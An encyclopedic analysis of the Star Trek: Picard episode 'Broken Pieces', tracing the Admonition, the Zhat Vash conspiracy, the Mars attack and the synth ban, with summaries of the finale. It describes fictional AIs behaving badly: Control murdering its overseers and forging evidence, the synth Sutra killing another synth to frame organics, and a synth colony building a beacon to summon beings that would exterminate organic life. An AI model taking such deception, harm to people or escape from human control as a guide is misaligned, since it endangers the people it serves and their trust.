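# Star Trek: Picard's "Broken Pieces" and the Admonition against synthetic life

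## Synthetic life in Star Trek before the episode

"Broken Pieces" is the eighth of ten episodes in the first season of *Star Trek: Picard*, an American science-fiction series on the streaming service CBS All Access. It came out on March 12, 2020. Michael Chabon wrote it and Maja Vrvilo directed it. The characters learn why their society outlawed the making of artificial people. The Zhat Vash, a secret Romulan order, believed an ancient warning called the Admonition, so it staged a massacre on Mars and let artificial workers take the blame.

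The story takes place in 2399. Earth belongs to the Federation, a union of planets. Most *Star Trek* series since the first in 1966 have followed the crews of Starfleet, the Federation's exploratory and military service. The Romulans are a secretive people and old rivals of the Federation. Characters in *Picard* use "synth" for any artificial person with a body, whether a mechanical laborer or a flesh-and-blood android.

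### Picard, Data and Bruce Maddox

Jean-Luc Picard (Patrick Stewart) was captain of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987. One of his officers was Data (Brent Spiner), an android with an artificial "positronic" brain that nobody in Starfleet knew how to copy. The episode "The Measure of a Man", broadcast on February 13, 1989, is about Data's legal status. Its writer, Melinda Snodgrass, had been an attorney before she wrote for television.

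In that episode, a Starfleet scientist, Bruce Maddox, wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids like him. Maddox promises to restore him afterwards with his memories intact. Data refuses because he thinks the procedure might preserve the facts in his memories but lose the feel of the experiences. When Starfleet orders him to comply, he resigns. Maddox argues that Data can't resign because he is Starfleet property.

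The dispute goes to a hearing. Picard speaks for Data, and because no lawyers are available, the judge makes Picard's own first officer, William Riker, argue for Maddox. Riker argues that Data is a machine and no more than the sum of his parts, and demonstrates this by switching him off. Guinan, a friend aboard ship, gives Picard his reply when she points out that Maddox wants to build many androids, and that a population of owned workers amounts to slavery. Picard then turns to Maddox's own criteria for sentience, which are intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Data clearly meets the first two. Nobody in the room, including the judge, can measure the third, and she rules that Data has the right to choose.

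The ruling was a narrower victory for Data than people tend to remember. The judge said she couldn't tell whether he was conscious, but ruled that he should decide for himself what happened to his body. When Data builds a daughter in a later episode, "The Offspring", Picard discovers that the ruling doesn't protect androids in general. Data sacrificed himself to save Picard in the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), and the question of what the Federation owed to other beings like him remained open.

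### Chabon's two kinds of computer story

For a long time, Data was the exception to *Star Trek*'s dangerous machines. TrekToday's *Chabon* reported an interview with Chabon, a Pulitzer Prize-winning novelist and a fan since he was about ten, while he was working on *Picard*. He saw "two competing strands" in how *Star Trek* had treated computers. The 1960s series favored dangerous ones, and his example was Nomad, a machine convinced that its mission is to wipe out humanity for being imperfect. "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), in which the crew race to disable a rogue computer that has total control of their ship, also fits this strand. He traced the other strand to Data, "an artificial human" whose stories are about what it means to be human. Chabon also placed his own short film "Calypso" there, in which a ship's computer, alone for a thousand years, rescues a castaway and doesn't want to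 lose him.

Murderous artificial intelligence had returned to *Star Trek* just before *Picard*. In the second season of *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019), the enemy is Control, an artificial intelligence that Starfleet's covert branch, Section 31, relies on. Control kills the branch's leaders by shutting off their life support, forges evidence, and tries to absorb an alien archive containing the galaxy's knowledge of artificial intelligence. A scientist who travels 950 years into the future finds that Control has destroyed all sentient life, and she makes more than 840 attempts to change that outcome. Vrvilo directed the episode that shows this future, a year before "Broken Pieces".

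*Discovery* takes place 142 years before *Picard*, and at the end of its second season Starfleet orders the surviving witnesses never to speak of the ship again, to prevent another Control. The public in Picard's time therefore presumably knows nothing about these events, but the audience came to the new series having recently seen that a machine in this fictional universe could wipe out all sentient life.

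### The attack on Mars and the synth ban

When *Picard* opens, the hero is a retired admiral with a vineyard in France. He gives a television interview on an anniversary of the supernova that destroyed the Romulan home world, and the interviewer's hostile questions supply most of the backstory. Metawitches' *Star Trek* (2020), a fan recap, transcribes much of the exchange.

Before the star exploded, the Romulans asked the Federation for help. Picard took up their cause and left the Enterprise to lead an armada of 10,000 ferries meant to carry 900 million people to safety. Then a group of synths on Mars dropped the planet's shields, hacked its defense net, and destroyed the armada and the Utopia Planitia shipyard. The explosions set fire to vapors in the stratosphere, and Mars is still burning at the time of the interview. The interviewer puts the death toll at 92,143.

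The second episode shows the attack, which took place fourteen years before the main story. It happened on First Contact Day, a holiday marking humanity's first meeting with aliens. Memory Alpha, the fan-written encyclopedia, gives the full date as April 5, 2385. Gizmodo's *The Mars Attacks, 2385* summarizes the official explanation as terrorism by rogue synthetic workers. The Federation banned synths and abandoned the rescue of the remaining Romulans. Picard resigned in protest. In the interview he calls the ban a mistake and admits, "We still don't know why the synthetics went rogue".

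Viewers soon had a better idea than he did. Swapna Krishna's *Recap* of the second episode, for the official *Star Trek* site, describes a synth that appears to receive new programming, takes down the defense grid, attacks its co-workers and then turns its weapon on itself, presumably so that nobody could examine the remains. That looks much more like sabotage than revolt. Krishna also notes that these synths have Data's pale skin and yellow eyes but are clearly non-sentient workhorses, and that their human colleagues treat them that way. Mark Laherty, reviewing the season for Strange Horizons, called their work on Mars "unpaid labour". Guinan had warned of something similar in a 1989 episode, though she was talking about workers who would also have Data's mind.

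The Federation banned the creation of all synths, including any like Data, even though the ones that attacked Mars had no minds, as far as anyone could tell. Making a synth of any kind now violates a galactic treaty. Agnes Jurati (Alison Pill), a scientist at the Daystrom Institute, where the Mars synths were developed, shows Picard a nearly deserted laboratory whose staff may do only theoretical work. She tells him that before the attack her group had come close to making androids of flesh and blood, but was still far from making sentient ones. The ban crushed Maddox, who had recruited her and led the work, and he disappeared.

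The season's makers were thinking mostly about the other half of that response, the abandoned rescue. Chabon created the series with Kirsten Beyer, Akiva Goldsman and Alex Kurtzman, and was its showrunner, the writer in overall charge. Stewart had not wanted to play Picard again, but changed his mind partly because the series could show a Federation that had gone wrong. In remarks to *Variety* that Gizmodo quoted, he called the show his response to "the world of Brexit and Trump". In an interview reported in Spokane Public Radio's *Patrick Stewart Didn't Want To Reprise Captain Picard In A Post-Brexit World* (2020), he said the European Union had always seemed to him a step toward a real Federation of Planets, and that Britain's decision to leave made him angry and embarrassed. He told Esquire that he wanted the audience to sense a national failure as well as a personal one.

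The Romulan refugees on screen recall pictures from the Syrian refugee crisis, and Hanelle Culpepper, who directed the first three episodes, compared the Romulans to Muslims, whom people stereotype because of what a few have done. These remarks are not about artificial intelligence, but the comparison fits the synths at least as well as the Romulans. Keith R.A. DeCandido's *Back to the Future* (Reactor, 2020) pairs the ban with the treatment of the refugees and calls both "depressingly timely".

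### The first seven episodes

The plot starts in Boston, where masked assassins kill the boyfriend of a young woman named Dahj (Isa Briones) and ask her where "the rest of you" are. She doesn't know what they mean. She then kills them all, to her own astonishment. A vision of Picard's face leads her to him. He recognizes her from *Daughter*, a painting Data made thirty years earlier, and concludes that she is an android and in some sense Data's child. Before he can help her, a second team of assassins, this time visibly Romulan, catches up with them and she dies in an explosion.

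Jurati explains that Maddox believed he could reconstitute Data's entire code, perhaps even his memories, from a single positronic neuron. The method produces androids in pairs, so Dahj has a twin, Soji Asha, also played by Briones. Soji believes that she is human and works aboard a derelict ship of the Borg, cyborgs who forcibly absorb other people into a collective mind. Romulans now control the ship, and one of them, Narek, is courting her.

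The name Zhat Vash first comes up in the second episode. Laris, a former Romulan intelligence agent who keeps house for Picard, suspects that Dahj's killers belong to this group, which is hidden inside the Romulan secret police, the Tal Shiar, and is far older. Her husband thinks the group is a myth. In a line quoted in Ryan Britt's *Is the Zhat Vash in Star Trek* (2020), Laris says its members feel "hate and fear and pure loathing for any form of synthetic life". She doesn't know why, only that they have kept the reason secret for thousands of years.

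The Romulans' fear of thinking machines was a new trait, and some fans objected. One commenter on Britt's article recalled a Romulan defector in *The Next Generation* who told Data that he knew plenty of cyberneticists who would love to get close to Data. Others replied that a people with that fear would still need experts on such machines.

In the same episode, Picard takes his suspicions to Starfleet, and they reach Commodore Oh (Tamlyn Tomita), its head of security. She appears to be a Vulcan, one of a people related to the Romulans and famous for their devotion to logic. Viewers learn, though Picard does not, that Oh already knows about the operation against Dahj. She complains that the android died before anyone could interrogate her. Oh's subordinate Narissa is a disguised Romulan and the sister of Narek, who is romancing Soji to learn where Maddox made her, because the conspirators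 believe that more synths live there. In the third episode, a Romulan woman whom doctors have freed from the Borg sees Soji and calls her "the destroyer". A captured assassin uses the same word before killing himself.

Picard hires a ship, La Sirena, from former Starfleet officer Cristóbal Rios. Jurati comes along, as does Raffi Musiker, Picard's former deputy, who lost her career when he resigned. They find Maddox in the fifth episode, and he tells Picard that he sent the twins to discover the true motive behind the synth ban. Jurati, Maddox's former lover, murders him while he lies injured in the ship's sickbay.

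The seventh episode, "Nepenthe", reveals part of Jurati's reason in a flashback to her meeting with Oh before the voyage. Oh forces a mind meld on her, a Vulcan technique for passing thoughts and memories directly between minds, and shows her a catastrophe that will follow if synthetic life survives. Jurati agrees to help and swallows a tracking device so that Oh's people can follow Picard. By the end of the episode she can't go on with it, and she injects herself with a poison that disables the tracker and puts her in a coma.

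Meanwhile, Narek gets the information he needs from Soji's dreams and tries to kill her with radiation. She escapes with Picard to the planet Nepenthe, where Riker lives with his wife Deanna Troi, another veteran of the Enterprise. Their son Thad died there of a rare disease. A cure existed, but doctors had to culture it in a positronic matrix, and after the ban no working matrix was available. DeCandido, in Reactor's *Baby steps…* (2020), thought the writers had contrived the tragedy, partly to keep Riker and Troi out of the rest of the plot, and a commenter asked why a biological disease should have anything to do with android brains. Both complaints seem fair, but Thad's death does give the ban a victim who was neither a synth nor a Romulan, from a family that had been friends with Data.

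Just before "Broken Pieces" aired on March 12, viewers knew that the Zhat Vash hunted synths, that its agents had help at the top of Starfleet security, and that something Oh put into Jurati's mind during a meld had made a gentle scientist kill a man she had loved. They knew it involved a disaster of some kind, but nobody outside the production could say more. DeCandido was impatient to find out, since he couldn't see how else Jurati might be redeemed, and he left open the possibility that the meld had simply brainwashed her. He also took the meld as proof that Oh was a real Vulcan and not a Romulan in disguise, which the episode contradicted six days later.

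The show had not yet revealed who reprogrammed the workers on Mars, although Metawitches had wondered after the first episode whether the Romulans were responsible. Viewers also had various theories about the source of the Zhat Vash's fear. Britt proposed Control, which had access to time travel and could have terrorized the ancient Romulans. One of DeCandido's readers decided that Oh came from the future and was trying to prevent a robot apocalypse. Another wondered whether synths were dangerous only because somebody else was waiting to take over an artificial mind and use it.

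## What the episode reveals about the warning and the Mars attack

### The initiation on Aia

"Broken Pieces" opens fourteen years before the main story, in the year of the Mars attack. The setting is Aia, the Grief World, a dead planet with an orange sky and eight suns. Commodore Oh, whom viewers know as Starfleet's head of security, addresses women in black hooded robes who stand around a pool of light with a waist-high rail of glowing energy. Metawitches counts ten women, while the blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek counts eight.

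Oh tells them that their "foremothers" came to this system to solve the riddle of its stars and found "a storehouse of preserved memories", which showed them how an earlier civilization had died. The Romulans never learned that civilization's name. They call the object it left behind "the Admonition", which Oh describes as a warning of "the horror and annihilation that came from the skies". The women who first endured it founded the Zhat Vash "to prevent a second coming of the Destroyers". Oh says the order has worked for hundreds of years. Laris, who is not a member, had said thousands, and nobody explains the difference.

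The initiates receive the Admonition by touching the rail. They begin to scream and see a rush of images, which the audience sees only in flashes. Scott Snowden's recap for Space.com lists exploding planets, vaporized cities, a humanoid fetus, a dead fox-like animal, and an android's face that turns into Data's. Then the women fall back from the rail. One shoots herself, another smashes her head with a rock, and a third tears at her own face. Ramdha, Narissa's aunt, kneels and pulls at her hair. Only Narissa is still standing, in tears. She tells Oh that they have to stop this and asks how. Oh replies, "On the world the humans call Mars."

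Oh had promised that anyone who endured would be stronger, and the official site's *Recap* treats Narissa's endurance as proof that she is worthy to join. This seems a terrible way to choose people, because the ritual gets rid of nearly everyone the visions overwhelm and leaves the mission to the one woman who can watch a civilization die and go straight on to planning. Metawitches guesses that she survived because she was already full of hate, and the Admonition gave her a target. Still, Jammer's Reviews found that the scene makes her and Oh "righteous True Believers" who sincerely think they are protecting all life.

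Ramdha survives but never recovers. She is the freed Borg who called Soji "the destroyer" in the third episode, and in the present she lies in a coma on the derelict cube, with Narissa at her bedside. Some time after the initiation, the Borg captured her ship and assimilated her, and her memories of what she had seen on Aia disabled the cube. "Breaking a Borg cube by the sheer force of your despair?" Narissa says, with something like pride. Jammer's Reviews points out that the dates don't quite fit, since a sign seen earlier in the season implied that people had been salvaging the cube for at least sixteen years, and Ramdha was still free fourteen years ago. Still, the story shows how strong these memories are and makes Jurati's collapse easier to believe. Reactor's reviewer, DeCandido, supposes that Oh gave Jurati a weaker version of them in the mind meld.

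Jammer's Reviews wonders why anyone would design a warning like the Zhat Vash's, which drives people to kill themselves before they can act on it. Snowden asks how a record hundreds of thousands of years old can contain an android like Data. Metawitches suggests that the initiates see their own interpretation of what the device presents, which would explain why Data appears to Romulans who fear him and not to Jurati, who doesn't. The episode answers neither question, but the finale answers the one about suicide.

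### Eight dots and eight suns

Nobody aboard La Sirena has seen any of this, so the crew have to work it out. Raffi does most of the thinking, with help from the ship's five emergency holograms. They all look like Rios because he chose an option that scanned him when he acquired the ship.

Raffi asks the navigation hologram, Enoch, about a figure that Romulans keep drawing, eight dots inside three intersecting circles. He thinks it represents an octonary, a planetary system with eight stars. Even seven-star systems are extremely rare, and he brings up an image of one, Nu Scorpii. Then he remembers that some ancient Romulan star atlases describe an octonary, though the accounts are supposedly apocryphal and modern charts leave the system out.

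That is enough for Raffi to correct an old mistake. While investigating the Mars attack, she had come across the phrase "Conclave of Eight" and had always taken it for the group that planned the attack. If the eight are suns, the Conclave is the place where the planners met. She has little evidence beyond a shared number, but the audience has heard Oh's speech and knows she is right. Memory Alpha's *Oh* still uses the older meaning, describing the commodore as "part of the Conclave of Eight". It also reports Chabon's remark that her name has a "curious relation" to *ohkuh*, the Vulcan word for eight.

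Raffi next asks the engineering hologram, Ian, how likely it is that eight stars would form this arrangement naturally. "Close to nil, I'd say," he answers. According to TV Tropes, the stars orbit each other in four pairs, the pairs orbit in two groups of four stars, and those two groups orbit each other, with Aia in the middle. Real observations somewhat support Ian's estimate. TrekMovie's review notes that astronomers have found two systems with seven stars, Nu Scorpii and AR Cassiopeiae, and none with more.

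So somebody built the eight-star system. Raffi imagines them capturing eight suns, hauling them across light-years and setting them in motion around one another. She thinks they went to that trouble because they had a very important warning to leave and wanted to be sure it attracted attention.

Snowden joked that these deductions make Sherlock Holmes look like Chief Wiggum, the hopeless policeman in *The Simpsons*. It is reasonable to infer that something "almost impossible in nature" is artificial, but the inference that it is a signpost is shakier. Hypable's recap records Ian's other explanation, that the builders may simply have been showing off. Even if the orbits are a signpost, they needn't point to a warning, and Raffi couldn't work out from them what the message was or whom it was for. She needs the witness in the sickbay to tell her that.

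### What Jurati and Rios know

Jurati wakes from her coma to find Picard standing over her. He tells her that she will surrender to the authorities for killing Maddox, and she agrees. When he asks how she could have done it, she explains that Oh put poison in her mind, along with a psychic block that stops her from discussing it. She still manages to tell him some of it. *Admonition*, an encyclopedia article, quotes her asking him, "Do you believe in hell?" She says that she didn't either until she saw it, and that she now thinks about suicide every day.

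The hell Jurati saw happened "thousands of centuries" ago, to a people who had created synthetic life. She says the galaxy has now reached the same threshold, and that the horror will return unless someone destroys even the possibility of synthetic life. Picard starts to ask about this threshold, and Soji, who has come in unnoticed, finishes for him. She says it is the coming of Seb-Cheneb, the Destroyer, and identifies herself as the Destroyer.

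Jammer's Reviews calls the age of the vision perhaps the most crucial information in the episode. Oh passed on to Jurati somebody's memory of the past and a Romulan theory about what it means. Until this episode, viewers could suppose that the vision showed the future.

Rios's evidence is more recent. He turns pale at the sight of Soji and locks himself in his cabin with a bottle. The holograms, which share pieces of his memory, call Soji Jana. Rios eventually tells Raffi that nine years earlier he was first officer of the Starfleet ship Ibn Majid under Captain Alonzo Vandermeer, whom he secretly saw as a father. In a remote region they met a tiny ship of unknown design carrying an ambassador called Beautiful Flower and his young protégée, Jana. The crew scanned the two passengers, reported a first contact to Starfleet, brought them aboard and gave them a meal, but a few hours later Vandermeer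 shot them both.

Vandermeer was obeying a "black flag directive" from Starfleet Security. He told Rios that Starfleet would have destroyed the Ibn Majid and everyone aboard if he had refused. Rios confronted him angrily, and Vandermeer put the phaser in his own mouth and fired. To protect the ship, Rios finished the cover-up. He beamed the two bodies into space, deleted the transporter record and let Starfleet believe that his captain had killed himself for no reason. Six months later, Rios was out of Starfleet with a diagnosis of "post-traumatic dysphoria". He still has a sketch Beautiful Flower made of him sitting with Jana, who looked identical to Soji. Raffi realizes at once that the two visitors were synths and had been killed for that reason.

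It isn't clear whether Vandermeer knew that his guests were synthetic. In Metawitches' account of a later scene, Rios doesn't know either, though he thinks knowing might have made the killing easier for the captain. According to TrekCore, Rios believes Vandermeer did know. Metawitches also makes a good objection to the order. The usual practice is to keep sources alive and question them, but Oh had her only two leads shot before anyone had found out where they came from. The Zhat Vash spent the next nine years looking for that place.

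### The conspiracy in the order it happened

The crew finally sit down together in the ship's mess and pool what they have. The scene jumps about a good deal. In story order, with the main dates from Memory Alpha, it comes to this:

| When | What happened, as the crew understand it |
|---|---|
| 200,000 to 300,000 years ago | A civilization creates synthetic life and perishes. Someone arranges eight suns around Aia and leaves the memories there. |
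| Hundreds of years ago | Romulans investigate the stars, endure the Admonition and found the Zhat Vash. |
| Mid-24th century | Noonien Soong builds Data and other androids. The Zhat Vash place Oh in Starfleet. |
| 2385 | Oh engineers the attack on Mars, and the Federation bans synths. Maddox later flees to a hidden world. |
| 2390 | Vandermeer kills Jana and Beautiful Flower, who come from that world, on Oh's order. |
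| 2390 to 2399 | The Zhat Vash hunt for the synths' home and learn its location from Soji. |

Recaps disagree about when Oh went undercover. Metawitches dates Soong's androids to "30 or 40 years ago", which is too late. DeCandido works from *The Next Generation*, in which Starfleet found Data about 28 years before the series began, and arrives at a date roughly sixty years before *Picard*. That agrees with Memory Alpha's mid-century date and means Oh spent decades rising through the service before she did anything on the scale of the Mars attack.

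She could pass as a Vulcan because she is half Vulcan and half Romulan, which also explains how a Romulan agent can perform a mind meld. According to Memory Alpha, Chabon said outside the episode that her Romulan mother and Vulcan father had posed as supporters of a movement to reunite the two peoples, that her real name is Nedar, and that she uses the name "Oh" as a sleeper agent.

Oh's assignment was to stop the Federation's work on synthetic life. As Raffi reconstructs it, Oh calculated that a big enough atrocity, apparently committed by synths, would frighten the Federation into outlawing them. The Federation did outlaw them after the attack. The Zhat Vash did not need to persuade anyone that the Admonition was true, or even mention it, because they had given the Federation a false reason for the ban.

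The attack also destroyed Picard's rescue fleet, so Oh and her colleagues sacrificed an enormous number of their own people. The official *Recap* concludes that they thought protecting the galaxy from artificial life was more important. Whatever their other faults, the Zhat Vash aren't using the Admonition as an excuse for Romulan self-interest.

Viewers can be sure that Oh was responsible for the Mars attack because they heard her name the target on Aia. The crew's theory that she was responsible is true and fits what they know, but they have less evidence for it. Jurati can testify that Oh recruited her to work against synths, and Rios can testify that Starfleet Security ordered two synths killed. Raffi has been suspicious about the attack for fourteen years. None of this shows that Oh was behind it, and a commenter at TrekMovie couldn't see how Raffi had learned some of what she tells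 the others about Oh. The episode also doesn't explain how the Zhat Vash took control of the workers, as The Spool noted.

Soji reasons that if the Zhat Vash have been hunting for Jana's world, and Narek got its location from her dreams, she has led them to her own family. She seizes control of the ship and sets a course for home. Rios regains control but agrees to take her there, with Narissa's fleet already on its way.

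### Two readings of the threat

Summaries of "Broken Pieces" tend to conflate the fear that synths will rise up and destroy organic life with the fear that sufficiently advanced synths will attract outsiders who will destroy it.

The episode gives some support to the idea of a revolt by synthetics. The Romulans call Soji "the Destroyer", and she applies the name to herself. Data's face appears among the images of ruin. When Raffi explains the warning at the mess table, she says, in Snowden's transcription, "We created synthetic lifeforms and they evolved." Late in the episode, Rios tells Picard that Soji needed only five minutes to hack his ship and that there may be a whole planet like her, and asks, "What if they're right?" Hypable's recap fully adopts this reading, describing a day when the Destroyer "leads synthetics in a revolt against organic lifeforms".

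But Oh says that the annihilation "came from the skies", which would be a strange way to describe machines that the victims had built at home. She also speaks of Destroyers in the plural, and of their second coming. The mess-table scene is more explicit. Picard explains that the ancient people seem to have believed in a dividing line in synthetic evolution, and Rios compares it to the invention of warp drive. In *Star Trek*'s history, humanity's first faster-than-light flight caught the attention of a passing Vulcan ship, which landed to make contact. Rios reasons that somebody also shows up when a people crosses this other line, and Jurati adds that it is somebody really bad. The official *Recap* likewise says that once a people crossed the line, "someone or something would show up to end them".

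Both views appear on the same TV Tropes page. One entry says the risk is that an artificial intelligence will evolve and draw the attention of something terrible, while others state outright that androids wiped out the lost civilization.

The summons theory has better support because it is the one the characters spell out. The case for a revolt rests mostly on a title and a face. The visions can't settle the matter because, as Metawitches observes, they show plenty of chaos but no conqueror. Even Soji's "Me" fits a summons quite well. She is answering a question about the threshold, so her arrival could be the sign that the galaxy has reached it, even if she kills nobody. The Romulans add to the confusion by using the same word for the girl and for whatever comes from the sky.

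The distinction changes what would count as evidence in Soji's favor. Jurati, who has dreamed of meeting her, asks whether she sleeps, eats and cries, and calls her "a wonder". Soji asks whether Jurati considers her a person, and works out that Oh sent Jurati to kill her. Jurati promises she never would, now that they have met. DeCandido cheered at this scene because Jurati sees that Soji is a person and not an evil creature. That is a good reply to somebody who expects Soji to turn on them, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a summons, which a kind synth could set off as easily as a cruel one.

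Jammer's Reviews asks why the danger should concern androids in particular when the Federation is full of advanced computers and holograms. If the worry is revolt, exempting these makes little sense, since a hologram that can fly a starship could presumably also crash it. If the worry is a summons, the exemption might be justified, provided that whoever is out there cares about only some artificial minds. TV Tropes infers that Data fell short of the threshold and that Soji, who is much more human, meets it. But no one in the episode can say where the threshold is, and no one asks whether the two artificial minds that helped Raffi decipher the signpost meet it.

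## The case for destroying synthetic life first, and how the season answers it

### The Zhat Vash argument

Nobody in "Broken Pieces" sets out the Zhat Vash's reasoning from beginning to end. Oh gives some of it on Aia, Jurati adds more from her sickbed, and the crew supply the rest in the mess. Put together, and made as strong as those scenes allow, the case is this:

1. Long ago, a civilization powerful enough to move stars died.
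2. It died because it had created synthetic life, which developed past a certain threshold.
3. The galaxy is now close to the same threshold.
4. If anyone crosses it, organic life will end, and nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.
5. The only sure way to stay below it is to destroy synthetic life and the ability to make it.
6. So almost any price is worth paying, as long as somebody survives to pay it.

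The argument doesn't require certainty that synthetic life will cause extinction. In a fan Q&A that TrekCore collected shortly before the seventh episode, Chabon guessed that the Federation was home to "trillions (quadrillions?)" of people. Suppose it is only one trillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save a billion lives on average, more than the 900 million Romulans the rescue fleet was going to carry. Someone who reasons this way can support attacking Mars even while admitting that the Admonition is probably a misunderstanding.

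Oh never makes this calculation on screen. It would explain why doubts about the Admonition don't bother her, but it supports destroying synths only if doing so makes the catastrophe less likely. If doing so makes the catastrophe even slightly more likely, the same huge numbers are a reason not to destroy them.

### What the crew could check

When the episode aired on March 12, the easiest of these claims to accept was that a civilization had died. Aia is dead, and nobody has ever met the builders of its star system. But the builders could have gone elsewhere, and the people who died on Aia may not have been the ones who moved the suns.

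All the evidence about what killed the lost people comes from the memories on Aia, and nobody knows who left them. The women who touched the rail all received the same recording, and Jurati received Oh's copy of it, so their accounts aren't independent evidence. Most of the women were in no condition to examine what they saw. Metawitches suggested that the lost people might have angered a more powerful species, and nothing in the images rules that out. Jurati is the only outside expert known to have seen the memories, and Oh gave her a psychic block meant to keep her quiet.

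Jana's existence weakens the claim that the threshold is near. She looked exactly like Soji and passed a Starfleet scan in 2390, so androids roughly as advanced as Soji had existed for at least nine years. Data was decades older, and no one had come in response to any of them. Either the threshold was further off than the Zhat Vash believed, or crossing it wasn't enough to bring anyone.

The crew are also evidence against the claim that everyone would die. Early humans were already living on Earth at the date the crew give for the catastrophe, so whatever killed the civilization on Aia left other organic life alone. A member of the Zhat Vash might reply that the Destroyers only attacked peoples who had built synths. That would still be a horrifying prospect for the Federation, but it would justify much less than a threat to all life would.

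The crew already knew that prevention had partly backfired. The ban emptied a laboratory where the Federation could have monitored Maddox, and he moved to a hidden world and continued his work there.

The harm this campaign caused was much easier to establish than the danger it was meant to prevent. The Mars attack alone killed more than 92,000 people and ended the Romulans' own rescue. The later dead include Jana, Beautiful Flower and Vandermeer, then Dahj, her boyfriend and Maddox, as well as Riker and Troi's son. Before leaving the derelict Borg ship to join the hunt for the synths, Narissa opens it to space and kills thousands of helpless drones. In the finale she reminds Narek that their parents died for the mission too. Hardly any of the victims outside the order had ever heard of the argument used to justify their deaths.

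### The replies aboard La Sirena

Jurati's meeting with Soji is the first time in the episode that anyone who has received the Admonition talks to a synth about it. Jurati admires her as "a technological masterpiece and a work of art", but has no answer when Soji asks whether she is a person to Jurati herself, "Not in theory". Soji guesses from this silence what Oh wanted, and only then does Jurati promise not to kill her. Later Jurati tells the crew that she is done with murder.

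Jurati hasn't found a mistake in the argument, and she apparently still believes what she saw. But she can no longer treat Soji's death as the removal of a hazard, and if Soji is a person, every synth the Zhat Vash kill counts as a loss. This is the right moral response to Soji, but it would hardly trouble Oh, who has already accepted the loss of a rescue fleet and could accept the loss of one small colony. Metawitches doubted how deeply Jurati had changed, because in the finale she pulls the eye from a dead synth's head to get past a scanner and barely apologizes.

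Rios worries, more practically, that a whole planet of synths may be able to do what Soji did to his ship. He raises this on the bridge just after Picard tells him that Starfleet betrayed both Vandermeer and its own principles, and that Oh couldn't have done it without other people who gave in to fear. Picard answers that the past is written but the future isn't, and that they have powerful tools, which SYFY Wire quotes as "Openness, optimism, and the spirit of curiosity." He says the other side has only secrecy and fear, and "fear is the great destroyer". He starts to say who isn't the destroyer, but Soji walks in before he can finish.

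This is a good answer to the way the Zhat Vash operate. They kept their evidence secret for centuries, so nobody could correct them, and they relied on the Federation's panic to get synthetics banned. If they had been open about the Admonition, others might have found the gaps in it, and someone curious might have asked who sent it.

Picard's appeal to optimism doesn't answer Rios's question about what Soji can do. She had shut down the ship's holograms, locked Rios out with a force field and called up a map of the Borg's transit network that she hadn't known she knew. Rios got his ship back through an override code he had set up, a lullaby of his mother's, rather than through optimism. The official *Recap* says the crew jumped to conclusions about Soji but calls their underlying point sound, since Picard doesn't know what she can do and the results would be catastrophic if she turned on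 them. Raffi had told him much the same, adding that Soji herself doesn't know either.

Chabon thought Picard could be wrong. In the Q&A collected by TrekCore, he said Starfleet had not performed well in the crisis fifteen years earlier "in Picard's eyes". Admiral Clancy, the Starfleet commander who refused Picard a ship earlier in the season, thinks Picard's attitude was unrealistic and even dangerous. Chabon said she might be right, or they might both be wrong.

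### The message reaches the synths

In "Et in Arcadia Ego, Part 1" (March 19, 2020), La Sirena reaches Soji's home planet, Coppelius, before the Romulans. Altan Inigo Soong (Brent Spiner), the son of the man who built Data, lives there with a colony of synths. Sutra (also Isa Briones), a golden-skinned synth, is the sister of the murdered Jana.

When Sutra hears what the Admonition did to Jurati, she suspects that its makers intended it for synthetic minds. She has learned the Vulcan mind meld, so she takes the memories from Jurati, and they make sense to her. This also explains the suicides. As DeCandido puts it in *I noticed a little turbulence* (2020), the Admonition drives Romulans mad because it isn't for organic brains.

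The blog A Future Worth Thinking About transcribes the message, in which the senders describe organic beings who long for perfection and therefore create synthetic life. Once the organic beings realize that their creations don't age, fall ill or die, they try to destroy them, and destroy themselves in the attempt. The senders call themselves an alliance of synthetic life beyond time and space. They say they are watching and will come if somebody signals, and they offer protection. The last line is "Your evolution will be their extinction." The message also includes the frequencies for the signal.

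The Zhat Vash themselves brought this invitation to the synths. Aia was missing from modern charts, and no synth is known to have been there. Oh carried the memories away from Aia and forced them on Jurati to turn her into an assassin. Jurati then went looking for synths on Oh's behalf and brought the memories to Sutra. Neither Oh nor Jurati had understood what the memories meant. If Oh had hired an ordinary killer, the synths of Coppelius might never have heard of the alliance.

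The crew had expected that crossing the threshold would automatically bring somebody, but the message also reveals that the alliance waits for a call, which explains why nobody came for Data or Jana. A synth has to decide to make that call, so it matters a great deal whether she is kind and whether anyone has given her a reason to want organic life gone. This makes Jurati's trust in Soji relevant, though it would have been no help against an automatic danger.

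Romulan legend had preserved this part fairly well. In "Part 2" (March 26), Narek tells Raffi, Rios and Elnor, Picard's young Romulan ally, about twin demons who come at the end of time. One beats a drum until her heart bursts. The other, Seb-Cheneb, the Destroyer, blows a horn that lets in a horde of worse demons, who do the killing. When Raffi asks whether he believes this prophecy, Narek answers, "No. I believe it's history" (Metawitches' transcription).

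### Why the synths build the beacon

Sutra wants to accept the alliance's offer, and Oh strengthens her case by bringing a fleet of 218 Romulan warships to sterilize the planet. The colony has no allies and only ten defensive "orchids" left, giant flowers that can drag a ship out of the sky. The Federation has outlawed the colony's inhabitants. Picard offers to take them away on La Sirena and plead their case, but Soong points out that the Federation didn't listen to him last time.

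Soji at first says there must be a way to survive without so many deaths. She questions Picard about the logic of sacrifice and wonders whether fear lies behind all killing. She is now weighing lives much as the Zhat Vash did, but to protect synths rather than organics. Sutra then frees Narek and, with his help, murders a fellow synth, Saga, so she can blame organics. The colony agrees to build a beacon, and Soji joins in.

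The fleet explains why the synths want help, but not why they should accept help that means killing everybody else. Metawitches objected that the synths could have run and waited out the ban, which didn't apply everywhere. But Sutra wants more than a rescue, and expects the alliance to unite synths across the galaxy and wipe out organic life.

She also knows very little about her rescuers. Like the Zhat Vash, she has a single message from strangers and no way to check it, and with the warships approaching she has no time to find one. A Future Worth Thinking About questions whether the senders want what is best for all synths, and suggests that Control, the murderous intelligence from *Discovery*, could be using the Admonition as a trick.

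### How Soji comes to stop it

Picard, under house arrest, tells Soji that claiming to have no choice is "a failure of imagination" and, according to Trek Report's *PICARD*, asks her not to let the Romulans turn the synths "into the monsters they fear". She keeps working on the beacon, and nobody on the planet can stop her by force. Raffi, Rios, Elnor and Narek try to blow up the beacon with a grenade hidden in a soccer ball, but Soji catches it in the air and throws it away.

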